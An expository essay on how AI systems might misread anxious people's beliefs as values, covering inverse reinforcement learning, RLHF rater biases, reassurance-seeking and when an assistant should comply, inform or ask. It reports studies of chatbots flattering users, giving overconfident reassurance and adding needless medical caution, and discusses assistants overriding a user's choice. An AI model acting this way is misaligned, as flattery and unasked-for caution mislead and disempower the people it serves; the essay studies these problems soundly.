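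In the outing example, some errors matter far more than others. Suppose the program uses the correct value for the person's believed risk, 0.2, but the person chooses twice as erratically as the program's model specifies. Their rare outings then imply that they value staying over going by 10 units, not 5, so the true severity of the harm is 125 and the program's estimate of 100 is a fifth too low. A small error about belief can distort the estimate more. If the person believes the risk is 0.002 and the program uses 0.001, the estimated severity doubles, although the two probabilities differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. This kind of error is especially likely in anxiety because many feared events are rare.

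An analyst can also learn the model of behaviour from data instead of writing it by hand, an approach that Skalse credits Shah and colleagues with pioneering in 2019. This may produce more accurate models, but Skalse doubts that any model will be free of error. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone is compatible with any rewards also applies to this approach. To learn how a person's biases turn rewards into actions, a program must know the rewards in some cases or make some other assumption about the person.

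### Newer methods with weaker assumptions

Some recent methods avoid specifying the person's mistakes in detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how much each person loses by choosing badly. The method keeps every set of rewards under which the person stays within that limit, then combines the results from many people, which can only narrow the possibilities. Kim and colleagues prove that this can recover rewards that explain ideal behaviour even when nobody in the data behaves almost ideally, if the people differ in informative enough ways. They tested the method on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model.

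To use this method on the person at home, the analyst has to know roughly how much the person loses by their mistake. If the analyst assumes a loss of at most 2 units a day, the true risk of 0.001 implies that the harm has a severity of at least 13,000 units. Raising the limit to 14 lowers that minimum to 1,000. The true severity of 100 becomes possible only when the limit reaches 14.9, the full value of the missed outing, and a limit that high excludes very little. Adding other people's choices would narrow the range, but only by assuming that everyone shares the same values, which an anxious person's avoidance calls into question.

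Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider people who gradually correct their mistakes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before finding that they like thrillers. They prove that if a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can find out which action is best for that person but can't reliably learn how much better it is than the others. They also prove that if the person's own estimates of the rewards approach the truth, an observer can recover the rewards from how often the person chooses each action.

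Someone who avoids outings may be neither kind of learner. They lose 14.9 units every day they stay at home, so their average loss hardly shrinks. Their estimate of an outing's value also stays at −5 instead of rising to 14.9, because they rarely go out and experience a safe one. An observer who relied on how often they go out would conclude that they prefer staying at home by 5 units.

*MA-UITD* (October 2026) infers the separate rewards of several individuals who interact. It first estimates their expectations from their behaviour, then uses those expectations to infer the rewards. It leaves the joint estimation of beliefs and rewards to future work. It also warns that behaviour provides little evidence about rewards in situations that the individuals never enter. Estimates for those situations depend mostly on the program's built-in assumptions.

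### When the person avoids the evidence

That warning applies to every method here, because avoidance keeps people out of the most informative situations. If someone turns down every outing, the analyst can infer only a lower limit on their expected loss. Knowing how much they would have to be paid to go would show the size of that loss, but not whether they think harm is likely or think it would be terrible.

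Paid outings might also change the person's beliefs, which several of these methods assume stay fixed. That change would be useful evidence. If the price falls after twenty safe outings, the person may have learned that the risk is smaller than they thought, though their distress may also have faded.

A harder problem is that avoidance can have causes other than how likely a person thinks the harm is and how bad it would be for them. The person with a Pavlovian bias knows that the risk is 0.001 and would lose only 100 from the harm, but feels a push of 19.9 units against leaving. They would pay 10 pence to insure the vase, so Reddy and colleagues' method would measure their belief correctly. But its model has no term for a reflex, so it would attribute the push to the harm and infer a loss of 20,000. It would make the same mistake with the person who foresees 19.9 units of distress, unless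 the analyst had included the unpleasantness of being outside as a separate reward. Observing more choices of the same kind wouldn't correct either mistake, because the inflated loss fits them perfectly.

Methods that estimate beliefs have rarely been tested on people, and none of the tests described here recruited participants for their anxiety. The closest work uses learning tasks, which have an advantage over IRL in daily life because the experimenter controls the outcomes and participants have to choose on every trial. Even in these tasks, the fitted models often attribute behavior to the wrong cause.

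A direct test would be to fit one of these programs to anxious people's choices and then tell them the true odds in a way they accept. People for whom the program estimates a believed risk of 0.2 and a harm of 100 should start going out, while those for whom it estimates an accurate belief and a harm of 20,000 should stay at home. If many people in the second group went out, the program would have misclassified their beliefs as values.

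## Training AI on feedback from anxious people

Inverse reinforcement learning uses records of what people do, but chatbots learn more from what people think of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often add artificial examples based on written principles, but human feedback remains central.

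### How a false belief enters the score

The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

Suppose the person who overestimates the danger of going out asks a chatbot how to spend Saturday. Answer A suggests a film at home and answer B suggests the usual outing. They expect B to leave them 5 units worse off than A, so if one unit equals one point of reward, they pick A 99.3% of the time and the reward model learns that A is better by 5. If they knew the true odds, they would favour B by 14.9. The formula has no term for what a rater thinks will happen, so the false belief distorts the score.

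The person who gives a bad outcome unusually great weight and the person who foresees distress would make the same picks, and the score is right for both. The person with the Pavlovian bias might well pick B when away from the street, so their ratings could be a better guide to what they value than their behaviour.

One rater's mistake matters less when a reward model pools many people. If one rater in ten has the false belief and the other nine always pick B, B still scores about 2.2 points higher. But scores depend on the question as well as the answer. When users rate their own conversations, most of those who ask whether it is really safe to go out today may think it isn't, and the chatbot can learn to answer that question the way they like.

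More ratings would not correct this. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses systems that must guess hidden facts, such as a user's beliefs and mood. Part of the error in the learned reward shrinks with more comparisons, but the part caused by a faulty model of the hidden facts remains.

### What raters expect to happen next

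Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose giving the rater's expectations a term of their own. They study comparisons between short clips of a robot's behaviour, and assume that a person scores each clip by

Σ r(s, a) + V(s_T).

The first term adds up the rewards during the clip. The second, V, is how well the person expects things to go from the state where the clip ends. Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and a rater wrongly thinks that leaving by the left edge brings it out on the right, next to the treasure. The rater will prefer clips in which the robot heads left. A program that treats the rater's beliefs about the grid as correct will infer that they like the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's program can represent the mistake in V and keep the reward on the treasure.

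They prove that this works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes what the person wants from whole futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, even if what they imagine is wrong. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two raters wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed it could pass through walls. The program recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, and more when V was large. Catastrophic expectations make V large, so learning from anxious raters would probably take more comparisons.

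Comparing clips with the same ending is quicker, because V cancels out. For the outing, both clips could end a year later with the person well and at home, one after an accident and the other after a quiet year. The rater then judges how bad the accident was, and their beliefs about how likely accidents are don't affect the answer.

That is harder with advice, because a chatbot's answer is over in a minute and nearly all its consequences come later, so most of what a rater cares about is in V. The method also doesn't cover false beliefs about risks within a clip. A rater may watch someone cross a road safely and give the clip a low rating because crossing seemed reckless, and the program will interpret the rating as a dislike of crossing roads.

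*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) examines another belief, the rater's estimate of how competent the AI will be. Competence can affect which action is best. For example, a clumsy driver should avoid a short cliff road that a driver who never slips should take. In the paper's model, raters judge each action by assuming that the AI will afterwards behave as they expect, rather than optimally. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, an error of 2 units could cause a loss of up to 20. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without noise and that the system follows every comparison.

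In a simulated grid with cliffs, a system could do worse when its rater either overestimated or underestimated how often it would move at random. A system that never moved at random scored 7.92 on average when the rater knew this, but only 3.49 when the rater thought one move in ten would be random. A system that moved at random half the time scored −8.45 with a rater who assumed perfect control and −7.36 with one who knew the true rate. But when one move in ten was random, the system did better with a rater who expected no random moves than with one who knew the true rate.

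Dandekar and colleagues then tested people by showing some of them a simulated car driving well and others the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither video. Everyone compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 people recruited, and only the answers they felt extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). A randomly chosen person who had seen the crashes was more cautious than a randomly chosen person who had seen good driving about 65% of the time. Neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video.

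So a single video can change ratings in a way that would count as a change in values under the Bradley-Terry formula. Nobody measured the participants' anxiety, but someone who arrives expecting crashes may resemble someone who has just watched one. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the system does, which they distinguish from picking clips to steer the ratings. A representative sample would help raters who lack information more than raters who learn slowly from safe outcomes.

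### Giving suspect ratings less weight

A developer could also leave raters' beliefs alone and trust some ratings less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a weight β, which they set separately for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias affected the rater's pick, θ is the threshold for doubting a pick, and k is how sharply the weight falls as D passes θ. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a pick with a D of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95 and a pick with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05, so early in training the second pick has about a twentieth of the first's influence.

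Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger known biases, such as anchoring on the first number one hears. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with a fixed weight gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 67.6% for models trained with adjusted weights and 42.4% for the model before this training. The gains exceeded 80 percentage points for the kinds of bias the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but were at most one point for the kinds where it was close to guessing.

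Each of those questions had a correct answer, but a request for help avoiding a flight doesn't. A judge that reads only the request and the pick can't tell an exaggerated risk from a well-founded dread, so it would discount both or neither. A low β can also increase the score difference the model learns. Suppose the judge flags every comparison on some subject, and raters pick A 88% of the time. The best fit makes β times the score difference equal to 2, so if β is 0.05, the difference is 40. A low β weakens a suspect rating only if trusted ratings on the same subject favor the opposite choice.

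Horter and colleagues warn of paternalism when a language model decides what is true despite a person's explicit feedback. They defend their approach by saying that they reinterpret people's feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that human choices are less rational. Anxiety research does not give developers the same justification for treating anxious people's caution as a known bias, because experiments disagree even on whether anxious people are more averse to losses.

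### Reassurance on demand

Clinicians worry more specifically that feedback from anxious people can favor replies that relieve worry briefly but increase it later. An anxious person asks whether a symptom is harmless, feels better when someone says yes, and asks again when the relief fades. A chatbot will keep answering long after a friend would have gotten tired of it. Suppose one reply relieves 5 units of worry at once but adds 8 over the following week, while another relieves 1 and adds none. The second reply is better by 4 units overall, but a user who rates only immediate relief will prefer the first by 4 and pick it 98% of the time.

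There is good evidence for the first half of that story, though not from anxious people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people on quarrels in which the user was probably at fault. People rated answers that took the user's side about 9% higher and trusted them more. The same answers made people less willing to repair the relationship, by 10% when they discussed a quarrel of their own. Sharma and colleagues used a program to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. In a separate set that users had rated, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions got more approval than average. The program judged what a conversation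 might lead to, and we don't know what happened to most of the users.

Other researchers have graded chatbots' replies to anxious requests. In a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) turned 360 reassurance-seeking posts from Reddit into questions for four models. Depending on the model, 68% to 98% of replies expressed too much certainty, and only 19% to 38% pointed out the pattern of reassurance-seeking. GPT-5.4 graded all the replies, including its own. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) used simulated patients and found that the most common breaches of professional boundaries were absolute reassurance and promises of zero risk. Warmth alone may not cause these problems, since in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026), instructions to be strongly validating lowered safety scores, but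 instructions to be moderately supportive did not.

These grades depend on a view of the right reply, and graders disagree. One of Wang's examples of excessive certainty is telling a user that worrying about ALS, a fatal nerve disease, can't cause it. That is true, and someone who believed otherwise would need to hear it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a teacher with a lump near her collarbone and an appointment already booked, who asks for comfort and not solutions. Models score well there for holding back advice, and GPT-4.1 scored 9 to the newer GPT-5's 4.5 with a reply that offered to keep repeating kind, true things. Under Wang's scheme, that reply might well count as feeding the cycle. Caution can feed the cycle too. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that needless advice to see a doctor or monitor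 symptoms encourages checking and "what if" thinking.

Evidence about anxious users is mostly self-report. For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 Reddit posts about AI and obsessive-compulsive disorder, 31 of which described compulsions that involved a chatbot. One person wrote that they had only moved their questions to ChatGPT, which their friends probably mistook for improvement. A single researcher coded the posts, and people who write about a problem are not typical users. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes one patient in her mid-twenties who asked ChatGPT how her emails sounded, what a boyfriend meant and whether a graduate school would accept her. She felt more confident at first, but less so over two years. Armstrong says the case can't establish the cause.

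Clinicians have theories about how this works, including the framework in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, but these are not measurements. On health anxiety, *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* says that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause compulsive symptom searching. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a meta-analysis of 25 trials with 4,158 people, found that chatbots built to deliver therapy reduced anxiety slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, those trials tested programs with a treatment plan, not assistants trained to please users.

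None of this work tests whether users ask for reassurance because they have the odds wrong or because they can't bear the uncertainty, and no published study appears to. Researchers could easily start by asking users to estimate the odds before and after an accurate answer, paying them for accurate estimates, and recording who asks for reassurance again.

### Comply, inform or ask

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a train to their sister's city. A flight would cost €120 less and suit them equally well, apart from whatever puts them off flying. The assistant puts the probability that they greatly overestimate the chance of a crash at p. It assumes that otherwise they know the odds and dread the flight anyway. It can book the train without comment, give them the accident figures first, or ask what puts them off flying and give the figures only if they fear a crash.

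Assume that a person who fears a crash will accept the figures and fly, which gains them €120. A person who dreads the flight itself will take the train anyway and find the figures as annoying as losing €20. The question costs either of them €4 in time and bother.

| | Fears a crash | Dreads the flight | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inform | 120 | −20 | 140p − 20 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 116 | −4 | 120p − 4 |

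Asking is best when p is between 3.3% and 80%. Below 3.3%, the assistant should book the train, and above 80%, it should give the figures without asking. When p is 50%, booking the train gains nothing, giving the figures gains €50, and asking gains €56. In general, a question is worth the expected gain from the best action after the answer, minus the expected gain from the best action now. Here that is €60 − €50 = €10, which is more than the €4 the question costs.

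Asking helps only if the answer is informative enough to change what the assistant does. If people give their real reason only 80% of the time, and p, the initial chance that a person fears a crash, is 50%, then someone who says they dread the flight still has a 20% chance of fearing a crash. Giving the figures is the better choice whenever that chance is above 14.3%, so the assistant would give them whatever the person said, and the question is worth nothing. If p is 20%, the same question is worth €8, because an answer of "dread" lowers the chance to 6% and the assistant would withhold the figures. The figures may also fail to persuade. If they convince only a quarter of the people who fear a crash, giving them unasked is better than booking the train only when p is above 40%.

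*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn from a person's demonstrations when the person may have neglected something, such as how close a mug of coffee passes to people. The robot asks the person to choose between two movements, picking the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Because it starts out uncertain about the neglected feature, it asks about that feature, and it explains to the person what to focus on. In simulations, targeting the questions improved the results by 13% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 people, targeted questions and explanations each helped the robot learn. The explanations made answering easier, but participants did not reliably prefer them, and some disliked having to ignore everything else.

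Asking the traveller whether they would fly if they could be sure of feeling calm separates the two reasons. Asking whether they would like a cheaper train ticket doesn't help, since everyone says yes. At even odds, if 90% of people answer in line with their real reason, the question about flying removes about half of the assistant's uncertainty (0.53 of one bit). The 80% reliable question removes 0.28 bits but is still useless at even odds, because no answer would change what the assistant does. Merker and colleagues' participants had nothing to fear from a mug, whereas telling an anxious person to concentrate on the crash might upset them or change their answer.

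Someone who keeps asking whether flying is safe may merely lack the figures, or may be unable to bear uncertainty. Suppose that after an accurate answer, 30% of the first group and 90% of the second would ask again. If both explanations start out equally likely, the chance that the person merely lacked the figures falls to 25% after one repeat and 10% after two. If unneeded figures do as much harm here as in the traveller's case, the assistant should by then stop repeating them, and could say that it has already answered and ask what would help. These percentages are invented, and a real person may just learn slowly, but each repeat makes a mere lack of figures less likely as long as people who can't bear uncertainty are more likely to ask again.

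### Respect and privacy

Treating someone's choice as a symptom can be insulting. A person who wants a train ticket hasn't asked for an opinion on their state of mind, and the assistant may be wrong about it. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, even if it means well. This is a strong objection to booking the flight anyway, or to listing the train where the traveller is unlikely to see it. It is a weaker objection to giving accurate safety figures once, because the traveller can ignore them. An assistant would mention a cheaper fare to anybody, and it can mention safety figures in the same way, without deciding that anyone is ill. Saying nothing isn't always respectful either, if it leaves a person paying €120 a trip for a mistake they would want to correct.

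The objection is stronger against reweighted training than against anything an assistant does in conversation. The traveller can tell the assistant that it has misunderstood, but a rater whose comparison counts a twentieth as much as other people's never finds out, and so can't object. Developers who use such weights could at least tell raters, show them the reason, and let them contest it.

Inferring anxiety also creates a health record that the person never agreed to. Privacy was a common obsession in the posts that Barkhuff read, and one user who had been confessing to ChatGPT panicked on realising that the conversations weren't private. If the assistant can remember the answer for ten trips, a €4 question pays for itself when p is only 0.33%, but the assistant then has to store a note about someone's fears. Researchers face the same trade-off. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues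 to single conversations, but separating a belief from a value usually requires following a person for longer.

Consent removes part of the difficulty, because users disclose only what they choose to. The psychiatric hospital Sheppard Pratt suggests that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder tell the chatbot they have it and ask for no reassurance, certainty or probability estimates. But a chatbot that follows this instruction also withholds the odds from people who misjudge them, and the instruction can't help people who don't know they have the disorder. Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of US cases are undetected or undiagnosed.

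An assistant can do a lot without inferring a diagnosis. Barkhuff suggests declining to answer a question the user has already asked many times, or pausing a conversation that has gone on for hours. An assistant can follow both rules using only the conversation. The traveller's assistant can also ask whether time, cost, comfort or safety matters most for this trip, and discard the answer once it has booked the ticket.
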